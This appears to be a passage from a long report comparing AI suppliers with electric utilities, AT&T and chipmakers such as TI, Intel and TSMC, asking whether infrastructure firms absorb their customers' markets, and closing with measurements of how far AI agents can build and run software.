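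Congress responded with the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935. It generally limited each holding company to a single integrated utility system, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The company could keep other businesses only if they were reasonably incidental, or economically necessary or appropriate, to running that system. Congress repealed the Act in 2005.

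The Act came too late to explain why power companies had stayed out of manufacturing, because electric motors already drove most factory machinery by 1929. The Act did not stop power companies from selling appliances either. In a 1952 survey that Toppila cites, 167 of 249 still did.

### Why power companies did not take over the factories

The most convincing reason power companies stayed out of many uses of electricity is that supplying it did not teach them their customers' trades. Detroit Edison's engineers could match a motor to a lathe, but the company could not learn from the meter what to make on the lathe or who would buy it. The uses that power companies did enter required little knowledge of this kind, or the same knowledge everywhere. A water heater that suited one kitchen would suit thousands of others, while a nut-and-bolt factory and a printing works had little in common beyond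 their motors.

Manufacturers could also generate their own power. In 1909, generators on factory premises still supplied 64 percent of the motor capacity in manufacturing. By 1919, utilities supplied 57 percent. While manufacturers were learning to use electricity, most could have ignored a utility that threatened to cut them off. By the time they depended on utilities, state regulators were supervising the rates.

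Local supply probably mattered less, since holding companies that operated across many cities did not become general manufacturers either. Serving only one city did limit the return on learning about a particular trade, because a company would have found few other customers there for what it learned.

The effect of regulation is harder to judge. A cap on the profit from selling current gives a supplier a reason to look for profit elsewhere, and the Kansas companies show how a supplier could shift the costs of a second business onto its regulated customers. A cap therefore keeps a supplier out of applications only if regulators also control what else it sells and how it divides its costs. By 1961, after decades of expanding regulation, Hale and Hale could describe electricity in *Competition or Control V* as "a comprehensively controlled industry", with federal, state and even municipal agencies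 holding sweeping powers over it.

### How well the four claims hold, and what AI shares

The claim that outsiders invent a technology's uses is largely true of electricity in factories, although salesmen and utility engineers helped. It is false for electric lighting. Electricity also spread slowly, as the precedent claims, but much of the delay came from the cost of replacing buildings and machines. That cost is a smaller obstacle for AI where the work is already done on a computer.

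Electricity is fairly good evidence that suppliers keep little of the value. Energy made up at most about 3 percent of manufacturers' production costs. If unit drive raised output by roughly the 20 or 30 percent that its early users reported, electricity suppliers cannot have received most of the gain. This fits the general pattern that Narayanan and Kapur found for infrastructure firms, though scholars disagree about whether economics or regulation caused it.

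Power companies did not run their industrial customers' businesses, but Insull still became one of the most influential men in the country. According to the Encyclopedia of Chicago, bribery of the city council became endemic as gas, electric and transit promoters competed for franchises. An infrastructure supplier can therefore gain a great deal of power over public life even when other companies control the applications.

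Like power companies, AI companies have very expensive equipment and sell much of their output by the unit. They could also end up with idle capacity, as Dunham did. Narayanan and Kapur describe the recent token shortage as temporary. If capacity outgrows demand, AI companies will have the same reason as the early utilities to build uses of their own.

The barriers that kept power companies out of the factories are mostly weaker for AI suppliers. A model can hold a good deal of general knowledge about insurance or engineering, and customers send it the text of the work itself, which is far more informative than a meter reading. One supplier can serve customers in many countries, so it can reuse what it learns about a trade. No regulator caps its returns. The remaining barrier is that customers can go elsewhere. They can switch to a competing supplier, an option that factories in a local utility's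 territory often lacked, or run an open-weight model on their own hardware, much as a factory could run its own generator. An open-weight model protects them only as long as it is good enough for the job.

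## Why did telephone and internet carriers not absorb the services on their networks?

A factory that disliked its power company's terms could buy a generator, but a telephone customer could not do the same because a private telephone line reaches nobody else. The American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) used its customers' dependence for decades to supply nearly everything on its network, including the telephones. Courts and regulators gradually allowed other companies to supply these products and services. Internet carriers later tried to sell their own services and mostly failed, for partly different reasons.

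### A carrier that was its own customer

By 1956 AT&T controlled 98 percent of US long-distance telephone facilities and 85 percent of local ones, according to *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017). Its local operating companies bought all their equipment from its manufacturing subsidiary, Western Electric, which therefore had over 90 percent of the market. Western Electric built on the research of another subsidiary, Bell Laboratories, and the whole group was known as the Bell System. Anyone outside the group who designed a better telephone had few potential buyers.

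In 1949, the US government sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split Western Electric into three competing companies. The Defense Department, which relied on Bell Laboratories for military research, lobbied hard against this. The attorney general asked AT&T to suggest concessions that would do it "no real injury", and in January 1956 the two sides settled on a court-enforced agreement called a consent decree. AT&T kept Western Electric, but had to license its 7,820 existing patents free of charge to almost anyone and stay out of every business except telecommunications. AT&T therefore could not enter the computer business, even though its researchers had invented the transistor.

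### What the free patents achieved

Watzinger and colleagues measured how much other companies built on Bell's inventions after the decree. They matched 4,533 Bell patents from before 1949 with 70,180 patents from other owners that had the same publication year, technology class and number of earlier citations. They counted how often later patents by other companies cited each group. Citations to the two groups followed the same trend from 1949 to 1954. From 1955, by which time AT&T and probably others knew the likely terms of the settlement, the Bell patents received 17 percent more citations over the next six years than they otherwise would have.

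The increase in inventions building on Bell's patents was modest, at about one more citation a year for every fifty patents. Most of it came from young, small companies and individual inventors, whose citations rose by 32 percent, against 6 percent for everyone else. Four large companies gained nothing from the decree because they already had patent agreements with Bell, and they cited its patents no more than before. This makes it less likely that citations rose just because interest in Bell's fields was growing.

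Almost none of the increase was in telecommunications equipment, the market targeted by the lawsuit. Watzinger and colleagues attribute this to foreclosure, because outside manufacturers could now use Bell's patents but the Bell operating companies still bought from Western Electric. A witness told Congress that it was "a useless thing to be permitted to manufacture under patent" without a market for the product. This explanation assumes that free licences would otherwise have helped inventors about equally in every industry. Watzinger and colleagues also checked whether few new ideas were left in telephone technology, and found no sign of this in Bell's own patenting in the field.

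Like the 1956 licences, open-weight models give outsiders a technology but not customers. They may help an application developer less if its rival also owns the office software or the phone through which people would reach the developer's product.

### Hush-A-Phone and Carterfone

American carriers had long been required to treat their customers alike. Ramzanali (2026), in *Testimony of Asad Ramzanali*, traces the rule to the telegraph company that Samuel Morse set up in 1846, whose bylaws provided that "the first to come shall be first served". In 1879 Connecticut extended its telegraph laws by adding the words "or telephone". These rules protected people who wanted to send a message but did little for those who wanted to sell something that worked with the network.

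AT&T's terms of service, which it filed with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), forbade customers to attach any device the telephone company had not supplied. The ban covered the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that snapped onto the mouthpiece so that people nearby could not overhear. Its maker had sold more than 125,000 since 1921. The maker complained to the FCC in December 1948, and the FCC took seven years to reject the complaint. The FCC accepted that the cup did no physical harm to the network but objected that the cup could make the speaker's voice fainter and less clear.

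The company won its appeal to the D.C. Circuit in *Hush-a-phone Corporation and Harry C. Tuttle, Petitioners, v. United States of America* (1956). The judges noted that a caller could get the same muffled sound by cupping a hand around the mouthpiece, which AT&T did not forbid, and that only the two people on the line would notice. They said customers had a right to use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental". They also thought it unfair that AT&T could sell a device until the FCC told it to stop, while a competitor needed permission first.

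The Carterfone went further, because it joined another communications system to the telephone network. Thomas Carter, a Texan inventor, began selling it in 1959 to people who used two-way radios in remote places such as oil rigs. An operator at the radio's base station set an ordinary telephone handset in the Carterfone's cradle so that the caller could talk to the person on the radio. AT&T sold nothing similar. It still threatened to suspend service on lines that used the device, according to History of Computer Communications' *Carterfone, ATT and the FCC 1948-1967*. In 1968 the FCC ruled the ban on outside attachments unlawful. Ramzanali credits the decision with creating the conditions for the answering machine, the fax machine and the modem, a device that let computers exchange data over telephone lines.

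### Basic and enhanced services

Once computers used the telephone network, the FCC had to decide what telephone companies could do with computers. It first tried to separate communications from data processing, but the two overlapped too much because telephone exchanges were turning into computers and computers were sending each other messages. In Computer II, an inquiry that began in 1976, the FCC instead divided services into basic and enhanced. A basic service only moved information from one place to another, while an enhanced service, such as an online database or a voice mailbox, did something more.

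In *Computer & Communications Industry Ass'n v. Federal Communications Commission* (1982), the D.C. Circuit reviewed the new rules and noted that carriers still had to offer basic transmission to all customers, including competitors, on an equal basis. A carrier with its own enhanced service had to sell the underlying transmission to rivals at the price it charged itself, according to The IT Law Wiki. The FCC did not regulate the price of enhanced services, and it stopped regulating equipment on the customer's premises. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, explained that AT&T could enter these markets only through a separate subsidiary.

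Computer II allowed a carrier to compete with its customers but made it harder for the carrier to favour its own services. The FCC later issued orders to replace the separate-subsidiary requirement with lighter safeguards. A federal appeals court threw out those orders because, by the FCC's account, the agency had not sufficiently justified the change.

### The break-up of 1984

Complaints continued after the new rules. In 1974 the government sued AT&T again, alleging that it still refused to connect rivals' equipment and long-distance services to its local networks and steered its own purchases to Western Electric. The Defense Department intervened again. William Baxter, the official in charge of the case, resisted pressure to settle until AT&T agreed to a break-up, which took effect on January 1, 1984.

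AT&T kept long distance, manufacturing and Bell Laboratories, and gave up its local companies, which became seven independent regional companies. The decree required the regional companies to give every long-distance carrier equal access to their lines and barred them from making telecommunications equipment. It also restricted their entry into other businesses, including information services. NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, reviewed those restrictions in 1985.

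The local companies soon used their freedom to buy from other suppliers. Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022) report in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* that Western Electric's share of the local companies' equipment purchases fell from 92 percent in 1982 to 58 percent in 1986. They also compared patenting in the technologies Bell had worked on with patenting in similar ones it had not. After the break-up, US inventors patented 19 percent more in Bell's fields than the comparison implied, with a plausible range of 7 to 31 percent. Bell's successors filed about 24 percent fewer patents, but no fewer of the most important ones, and other companies more than made up the difference.

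These results complicate the theory that supplier and user both invent too little when they are separate. Under that theory, the Bell System should have been a fairly good arrangement, because one owner benefited from inventions on both sides. But Bell also controlled whether anyone else could reach customers, and it seems to have kept out more inventions than integration encouraged. Patents are a rough measure of innovation, but Watzinger and Schnitzer found that research spending in the industry also rose.

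They also suggest that regulation may have given AT&T a motive to exclude rivals. Regulators held down local telephone rates, so the company could earn more by using its local lines to protect its less regulated businesses. The Kansas gas companies that sold stoves at a loss had a similar motive.

### Intelligence at the edges

The right to connect a device would have been less useful if every new service had still required changes inside the network. In the telephone system, the exchanges did most of the processing, and the telephone was a simple instrument. The internet instead follows the end-to-end principle, under which the network moves data and the computers at its edges do everything specific to an application.

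In a file transfer, for example, any link or router along the way can corrupt the data, and so can the receiving computer's disk. The receiver therefore has to compare the finished file with what the sender meant to send, however carefully the network checks each step. Checks inside the network can save time, but they cannot replace this final check, so engineers can leave most of them out and keep the network simple.

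A simple network can support uses that its builders never thought of. Two people can try a new kind of video call by installing the right software on their own computers, and their carrier does not have to approve it, change anything or know about it. The carrier can see where data goes and how much there is, but it learns much less about what the data is for, especially if the users encrypt it. Carriers can depart from this design by inspecting traffic and slowing some of it down. That possibility led to the long dispute over net neutrality, the proposed rule that carriers must treat all traffic alike.

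In most AI applications, the intelligence is centralised in a model that runs on the supplier's computers. Kshirsagar's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* contrasts this with cloud computing, where Netflix and Uber rented Amazon's servers but ran their own code. It describes a company that builds on a model as "renting cognition".

A supplier that hosts a model must process the content of each request to answer it, although a contract may forbid it to keep or study that content. It can also alter an application by changing the model, without touching the developer's software. In both respects it is closer to the old telephone exchange than to an internet carrier. The developer still keeps some of the intelligence at the edge of the network, in its instructions, data, tools and tests. If the developer runs an open-weight model on its own machines, all of the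 intelligence stays at the edge.

### The fibre boom and the carriers' own services

During the late 1990s investors poured money into fibre-optic networks because they believed internet traffic would fill them. Narayanan and Kapur write that capacity grew 186,000-fold in seven years, or almost sixfold every year. Much of that growth must have come from better optical equipment, since nobody could have laid cable so fast. Prices then collapsed, and telecommunications companies lost roughly $2 trillion in market value. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell by nearly 80 percent between March 2000 and October 2002. Ramzanali blames financial engineering and fraud as well as overbuilding.

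WorldCom, one of the largest carriers, went bankrupt in 2002, and stronger companies bought the networks of failed ones. By the mid-2000s, a handful of carriers controlled most broadband infrastructure. But the fibre was still in the ground, and online shops, streaming services and cloud companies built their businesses on it. Kshirsagar doubts that a crash in AI would leave behind anything as useful, because he thinks AI chips have a useful life of only one to three years. He later called this view one of his "provocative claims".

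Carriers did not want to be "dumb pipes", companies that only move other people's data. In the 1990s some of them offered "walled gardens", closed sets of services for their own subscribers. These failed, probably because anyone with an ordinary internet connection had far more to choose from. Later attempts cost more. AT&T, by then a new company grown out of one of the regional carriers, bought the film and television group Time Warner in 2018 and spun it off four years later. Verizon bought the internet companies AOL and Yahoo and sold them in 2021. Neither carrier had learned much about choosing films or running a website from owning the lines, and their subscribers could still use other companies' services.

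### Competition or law

Narayanan and Kapur think competition explains why carriers kept so little of the value. When one carrier's capacity is as good as another's, each must cut its price towards the cost of supplying it. Kshirsagar thinks regulation was a large part of the reason, but also mentions that carriers could not easily see which applications were succeeding and faced technical barriers to building their own.

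Competition and regulation each explain part of the history. Competition cannot have ended AT&T's control over telephones, because AT&T had almost no competitors until the law created some. Regulation poorly explains the collapse in fibre prices, which happened because too many companies built on the same routes. But that competition also had legal origins. In 1971 regulators made AT&T connect its network to that of MCI, a newcomer that carried long-distance calls by microwave, and the 1984 break-up extended equal access to all such companies. Neither explanation fits the broadband carriers well. There were few of them, and the rules on how they could treat other people's services were in dispute for years, yet they still failed at content. Their ignorance of the content business and their customers' access to the open internet explain that failure better than thin margins or strict rules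 do.

If the competition view is right, AI suppliers' prices will fall without a regulator, because several companies offer similar models, none has a local monopoly, and customers can switch easily.

Kshirsagar is less optimistic for customers, and expects the cloud companies and their partners among the model developers to take a share of the gains at several layers at once. No regulator caps the price of tokens, and model suppliers have no common-carrier duty to serve everyone on similar terms, though Ramzanali and Rajan (2026) propose one in *AI Neutrality*. Suppliers can also learn from usage patterns which applications are worth copying, and companies such as Microsoft and Google already sell products that compete with their customers'.

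Prices are a better test of the disagreement than whether suppliers move into applications, since both sides expect them to. If the price of a given quality of model output falls close to the cost of producing it, without a legal cap, Narayanan and Kapur will look right. If several comparable suppliers keep their margins for years, the law probably mattered more in telecommunications than they allow.

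### The four claims

Outsiders invented most of what people do on the internet, so the claim about invention holds well there. For the telephone, it holds only for the period after the law let outsiders in. Before that, AT&T invented most of what was made for its network, and it threatened to disconnect customers who used some of the outsiders' inventions.

That threat did much to slow the spread of telephone attachments. Hush-A-Phone waited almost eight years for a favourable ruling and Carter waited nine, although both had working products throughout. Agents that design and build applications faster would not shorten this kind of delay. On the internet, nobody needed the carrier's permission, so a new service could spread as quickly as people installed the software.

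Many fibre companies went bankrupt, which fits the claim that suppliers keep little of the value. The Bell System is a counterexample because it kept both the calling and equipment businesses, although regulators limited its rate of return.

AT&T is also a clear counterexample to the claim that suppliers gain little control over their users' affairs. Before the courts and the FCC intervened, it could cut off a customer for attaching a cup to a telephone. It also had influence over the government, and the Defense Department's reliance on Bell Laboratories helped AT&T delay a break-up for 28 years.

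## What happened when chipmakers entered their customers' markets?

Semiconductors are the closest of the three precedents to AI. A chip does part of the work inside the finished product, whereas a power line or telephone line only delivers electricity or a signal to it. Chipmakers also tried to compete with their customers by selling finished products.

### A part that fits almost anything

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg describe the chip's generic function as binary logic, meaning operations on signals that have only two values. Most machines turn an input into a desired result through a series of steps. A washing machine, for example, moves its parts and opens and closes its valves in a set order. Circuits can carry out or control many such steps, including some that few people would once have called computing, such as mixing fuel and air for a car engine.

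Chips became so cheap because the same circuits could be used in many different products. A mechanical clock, for example, slows its motion with gears, which come in so many sizes and tooth counts that no factory could make a standard set for everyone. An electronic clock can use a chain of identical circuits called flip-flops, each of which halves the rate of a signal. Fifteen of them reduce a typical quartz crystal's 32,768 pulses a second to one. The same flip-flops work in a computer. A general-purpose circuit often needs far more parts than a mechanism designed for the job, but mass production made the parts so cheap that the number needed stopped mattering.

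The first commercial microprocessor, Intel's 4004 of 1971, began as a customer's order. In 1969 the Japanese calculator maker Busicom brought Intel a design for about eight chips that it could use in several calculator models by changing a stored program. *A Craving for Calculation* (2024) recounts that Intel's Ted Hoff thought the design too expensive and proposed four chips instead, with a single processor to carry out all the instructions. That processor became the 4004, and manufacturers could then adapt a standard chip to a new product by writing a program for it, much as application developers now adapt a general model with instructions and data.

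### Texas Instruments and the pocket calculator

In 1965 Patrick Haggerty, the president of Texas Instruments (TI), wanted a calculator that would fit in a coat pocket and cost less than $100. Calculators at the time were the size of typewriters and cost well over $1,000. A team under Jack Kilby, a pioneer of the integrated circuit, had a prototype by the end of 1966, but TI could not yet make the dense chips for it in commercial quantities.

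Other companies reached the market first, some of them with TI's chips. Bowmar, an Indiana maker of LED number displays, had trouble selling them to calculator makers, so it built its own calculator. The 901B, released in 1971, used a TI chip and TI keys and sold for $240. By 1973, Bowmar was the biggest calculator company in the world, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Consumer Electronics Hall of Fame*.

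TI released its own pocket calculator in 1972 and had overtaken Bowmar by 1974. Other chipmakers also began selling calculators, tired of seeing their customers profit from chips "by throwing them into a plastic case along with a few buttons", as *A Craving for Calculation* puts it.

An example shows how this squeezed the customers. Suppose a chip costs $5 to make and sells for $12, and the other parts and assembly cost $10. An independent calculator maker has to charge at least $22 to cover its costs. The chipmaker can sell the same calculator for $20 and still earn $5. But it would have earned $7 by selling the chip alone, so it gains only if the lower price raises sales by more than 40 percent, or if another chipmaker was about to take the chip business anyway. Lower prices did attract many buyers in the early 1970s, and people bought seven million pocket calculators in 1973.

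Bowmar lost $20 million after tax in the fiscal year ending September 1974 and defaulted on about $35 million in loans. IEEE Spectrum dates its bankruptcy to 1976, but the Old Calculator Museum's *Bowmar Instruments Corp. Files for Bankruptcy*, which draws on a magazine report from May 1975, dates the filing to February 10, 1975.

Whether TI practised foreclosure is uncertain. IEEE Spectrum says that at the start of 1975 Bowmar could not get enough of the newest chips, some of which came from TI. A web page on facele.eu claims, without evidence, that many of the components Bowmar bought from TI were defective or late. A shortage would have hurt Bowmar whether TI intended it or just supplied its own factories first. But rivals with no chip plants also undercut Bowmar, using cheap cases, cheap labour and chips that almost anyone could buy, some from Hitachi and NEC in Japan. TI therefore did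 not control access to the market. Bowmar's debts and higher costs probably did as much harm as its dependence on TI.

Other customers found ways to protect themselves. Allen-Bradley did not want to rely on TI alone, so it brought in a new company, MOS Technology, as a second supplier. Commodore, another calculator maker, bought MOS Technology in 1976. MITS, a small company in New Mexico that the price war had also brought to a crisis, turned to building the Altair 8800, one of the first personal computers, around an Intel processor. The chipmakers' entry helped push an outsider from calculators, an obvious use of chips, to personal computers, a much less obvious use that proved more important.

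### Intel's watches

In 1972 Intel bought Microma, whose digital watches had liquid-crystal displays and ran on an Intel chip. According to Intel's 1975 annual report, growth at Microma partly offset weak component sales that year. But in 1978 Intel sold the Microma name to a Swiss company and the designs to Timex, according to Silicon Valley Watcher's *A short 42 year history of high tech watches*. Gordon Moore, one of Intel's founders, kept wearing what he called "my $15 million watch" as a reminder of the loss.

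Moore told New Hampshire Public Radio (2013) that Intel had hoped to add other functions to the watch. The broadcaster attributes the failure to chips that were not yet small and powerful enough to do much in a watch besides tell the time. That explains why the larger plan failed, but not why Intel failed to make money from ordinary digital watches, which were selling very well. TI's $19.95 watch was a craze.

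TI's success did not last either. According to CNN, TI cut the price of its watch to $9.95 within a year, cheaper copies arrived from Asia in 1978, and TI left the business in 1981. By then the whole company was struggling. Time's *Products fizzle and profits plummet at Texas Instruments* reported a 55 percent fall in profits over nine months and 2,800 layoffs, though these figures include TI's chip business as well as its consumer products.

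TI did better in calculators than Intel did in watches partly because a basic calculator was little more than chips, a display and a case. A company that could make the chips cheaply already had most of what it needed to compete. Millions of people also had arithmetic to do, so nobody had to invent a use for the machine. Watches also contained little besides a chip and a display, but people chose them partly for their looks, and Intel had no experience of selling to the public. TI competed on price in both markets. Its cost advantage depended on making better or cheaper chips than its rivals could buy, and it shrank once everyone could buy good chips.

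### How Intel reassured the companies it could have squeezed

The watches led Moore to insist that Intel stay out of personal computers and other consumer products, according to EEJournal (2015). By the 1990s, though, Intel's processors were in most personal computers, and the company had to decide what to do about complements, the hardware and software that make a processor more useful.

Gawer and Henderson (2007), in *Platform Owner Entry and Innovation in Complementary Markets*, studied Intel's decisions about whether to enter markets for products that complement its processors. They found that Intel did not believe it had the capabilities to enter every such market, so it needed many other companies to enter them. Those companies had good reason to fear that once they had paid to develop a product, Intel would release a rival version and sell it cheaply, because it would still profit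 from the processors. A company that expected this might not develop the product.

A supplier in this position can lose money by being too aggressive. Suppose each of a hundred outside developers brings a chipmaker an extra $1 million a year from processor sales. If the chipmaker took over the four best products and earned $5 million a year from each, it would gain $20 million a year, but it would be worse off if this scared away more than twenty of the other developers.

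Intel mainly entered markets for products that connected the processor to the rest of the computer. It sold chipsets, which carry data between the processor and other components, and motherboards, the main circuit boards of computers. A new processor is of little use until someone makes boards that fit it, so Intel could speed up sales of its processors by making the boards itself. It left most application software and most attachments, such as printers, to other companies. One exception was ProShare, a videoconferencing product that Intel's company timeline, *One spring afternoon in 1968*, lists under 1994.

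Intel also worked with other companies on common standards for connections, such as PCI for expansion cards and USB for external devices, which gave outsiders a stable design to build for. Gawer and Henderson emphasise that Intel used its organisational structure and processes to make its promises believable. A research group, the Intel Architecture Lab, developed many of the shared interfaces and helped outside companies use them. Its task was to increase demand for processors, not to earn a profit itself. A manager whose success depends on selling processors has little reason to squeeze a software company that helps to sell them, while the head of a division that sells competing software has a strong reason to do so. This arrangement was weaker than a contract because Intel could reorganise whenever it liked.

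### TSMC's promise

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) built its business on staying out of its customers' markets. Morris Chang founded it in 1987, after a long career at Texas Instruments, where he had run the chip business and, for a time, consumer products. Most chip companies then designed chips and made them in their own factories. A designer without a factory had to rent spare capacity from one of these companies, which meant giving its designs to a possible competitor that might also put its own chips first when the factory was busy. TSMC promised to make chips only to other companies' designs and never to sell chips of its own.

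TSMC's promise not to compete with its customers was worth money because it let them share their plans. A chip designer has to tell its manufacturer what it is making, how many and by when, often long before the product goes on sale. Competitors such as Nvidia and AMD could both use TSMC without giving this information to a rival. Apple had relied on Samsung to make its phone processors, but Samsung became its main competitor in phones, and from 2014 Apple moved the work to TSMC. TSMC's manufacturing quality mattered too, so nobody can say how much of its business came from the promise alone.

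Having many customers then helped TSMC improve its manufacturing. A chipmaker produces fewer faulty chips with practice, and what it learns from working for one customer helps it serve the others. This is a version of the horizontal externality in Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model. A larger volume also spread the cost of new factories, which eventually reached tens of billions of dollars each. Competitors dropped out as these costs rose. GlobalFoundries, another contract manufacturer, gave up on the most advanced chips in 2018. Narayanan and Kapur argue that TSMC ended up with a near-monopoly in leading-edge fabrication, and that this is why it escaped the thin margins of most infrastructure businesses.

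TSMC has great power even though it has not entered any of its customers' markets. In 2020 the United States restricted the use of American chipmaking technology to produce chips designed by Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and network equipment. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei, which lost its source of the most advanced phone processors. Huawei's skill at designing chips and selling phones did not help it replace TSMC's factories. The US government made the decision, so in this case TSMC's position gave power to a government that could put pressure on the company.

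TSMC's promise not to compete with its customers does not cover prices or who gets capacity when it is scarce. The promise was easiest to trust in TSMC's early years, when customers could have gone elsewhere if the company had broken it. They now have few alternatives, so they depend more on TSMC's own interest in keeping it. That interest is still strong, because to compete, TSMC would have to learn to design chips that could beat those of its best customers.

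### How app developers respond

Software platforms provide better data on what happens when a supplier enters its customers' markets. In 2015 Google, which owns the Android phone system, launched Google Photos in competition with independent photography apps. Foerderer and colleagues (2018), in *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?*, followed 6,620 apps and compared photography apps with similar apps that Google's entry did not affect. They estimated that the entry made major updates to photography apps 9.6 percent more likely. This was probably because Google drew users' attention to photography apps in general. However, more frequent updates do not mean higher profits, since a developer might update an app more often while its business was getting worse.

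*Threat of Platform-Owner Entry and Complementor Responses*, another study of Android, found that developers changed both what they worked on and how they made money when Google threatened to enter their markets. Google may have pushed some of them into less lucrative areas, but it may also have kept them from duplicating existing apps. A supplier's entry can change who profits from the most obvious uses without reducing the total amount of invention, which is consistent with the MITS story.

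### The four claims, and what chipmakers lacked

Outsiders mostly did invent the uses for chips, though the pocket calculator is a partial exception. A customer even contributed a good deal to the microprocessor itself.

The claim that general-purpose technologies spread slowly does not hold for calculators. Personal computers did not match the calculator's 1973 sales of seven million until 1985, although both products benefited from the same rapid fall in chip prices. Computers took longer because they depended on co-invention, which meant developing software and working out what to do with the machines. A calculator was useful as soon as its owner switched it on. AI may likewise spread very quickly in jobs where the need is already obvious, even if it takes decades to change how whole organisations work.

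The history of the chip industry only partly supports the claim that suppliers keep little of the value. In 1985 Intel stopped making DRAM, the most common kind of memory chip, after a long struggle with Japanese competitors. It then prospered by selling processors that customers could not easily replace. TSMC is in an even stronger position. The number of good alternatives available to customers mattered more than whether the product was infrastructure or an application.

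A chipmaker's control over its customers also depends on whether they can buy elsewhere. Calculator makers could buy chips from several suppliers, so Texas Instruments could outcompete them but not shut them all out. Huawei had no equivalent alternative to TSMC.

Even so, a chipmaker could not easily spread from one application to the next. Its chips contained little knowledge of its customers' trades, and after selling them it could not see how people used them or change what the chips did. TI learned little about fashion or jewellery shops from its success in calculators, and each new product needed its own design, assembly line and sales force. A model supplier is less limited in what it knows and can observe, and it can deliver a new application over the connection its customers already have.

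Intel courted outside developers because it did not believe it could enter every market itself. AI suppliers have already moved into coding tools, and they may be less convinced that they face the same limit if their own agents can do much of the work of building and running each new application. They would then have less reason to reassure outside developers as Intel did.

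## How far can AI systems invent, build and run their own applications?

By late 2026, AI agents could build a good deal of ordinary software from a description, and could run narrow, well-documented procedures while a person checked some of the results. They were much weaker at inventing uses. Most good measurements concern software, and many come from AI companies, whose staff are unusually skilled users and have the newest models, so an insurer or a machine shop would probably get less from the same agents.

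### Building software

The best-known measure of what agents can build comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. METR pays software engineers and other specialists to complete tasks, records how long they take, and gives agents the same tasks six times each. It then estimates each agent's time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in human working time, at which the agent should succeed half the time. The fitted curve has roughly this form, where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs and h is the horizon:

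p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, p is one half. The number β sets how fast p falls as tasks get longer. If β were 1, an agent with a 40-hour horizon would succeed at least 80 percent of the time only on tasks of up to ten hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* argues that this 80 percent horizon is more useful than the 50 percent horizon for deciding how much work to hand over without review. Neither horizon measures how long an agent can work alone, and agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person would.

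Horizons have grown quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the horizon at about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. The second estimate had a wide range, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. In November, METR researchers published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow about tenfold in a year.

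The growth rate seems more reliable than any single horizon. A blog post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, while the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. But steady doubling need not mean steady progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them thirty. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

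Agents do considerably worse on the work that AI companies give them than on METR's tasks. OpenAI estimated that its agents completed, without human intervention, 46 percent of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13 to 35 percent. Some of this improvement may have come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. The results imply a 50 percent horizon of perhaps two or three hours in October, compared with a working week on METR's tasks.

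*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes the same comparison at 80 percent reliability. Benchmark scores implied that the best model on September 1 could handle 26.7-hour tasks. Naam calculates that this was 133 times the horizon on OpenAI's internal work and 177 times the horizon on Google's, which would put the internal horizons at about 12 and 9 minutes. The 26.7-hour figure is extrapolated from other tests, and some of the internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone, so the true gap could be much smaller.

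There are good reasons to expect some gap. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, and a program can check whether the agent succeeded. METR compares agents with people who are new to the project, not with employees who already know it, and has found that agents' scores drop substantially when it judges their work as a whole. It seems likely that the charts measure something narrower than people often assume, though Naam treats the gap as proof that they are wrong. The internal figures are a better guide to whether agents can build an insurer's claims system, because that work is also full of unstated requirements.

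### What agents have built

The largest projects show how much AI systems depend on having a way to check their work. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Its *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) describes how dozens of agents wrote the proof in 11 days under one researcher. The project was huge, but its goal was completely precise, mathematicians had already proved the theorem in the 1990s, and the agents could check every step by computer. Few businesses have anything comparable. In October OpenAI withdrew three mathematical manuscripts a day after releasing them with other results from an internal model, because a sign error undermined one of the arguments and the work that relied on it.

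Tests catch many mistakes in ordinary programs, but not all. *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon* (Weale, Yang and Biernat, 2026) describes a Google experiment on the company's own toolkit for building agents, which had about 205,000 lines of code and nearly 17,000 tests. Engineers wrote the prompts and a set of rules, then left the model to run unattended for 11 hours, looking for the causes of slow performance. Google adopted two of its changes, which cut the time to prepare long sessions by about 40 percent and the time to load the package by 21 percent. The run replaced a lot of searching and programming, but reviewers still had to know the toolkit well enough to reject the other four proposals.

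Agents have also built products for sale. Anthropic staff reported in January 2026 that Claude Code had written most of Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, in less than two weeks. People chose the architecture and features, and each supervised several copies of Claude at once. This is probably the clearest case of a model supplier using its technology to build an application of it. The conditions were favourable, since Cowork's makers knew Claude Code well and could build on it.

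Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code by October 2026, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Both can be true because a person can direct a change without writing much of it. These figures don't measure how much work people did, since a one-sentence correction and a day of rewriting would both count as human involvement.

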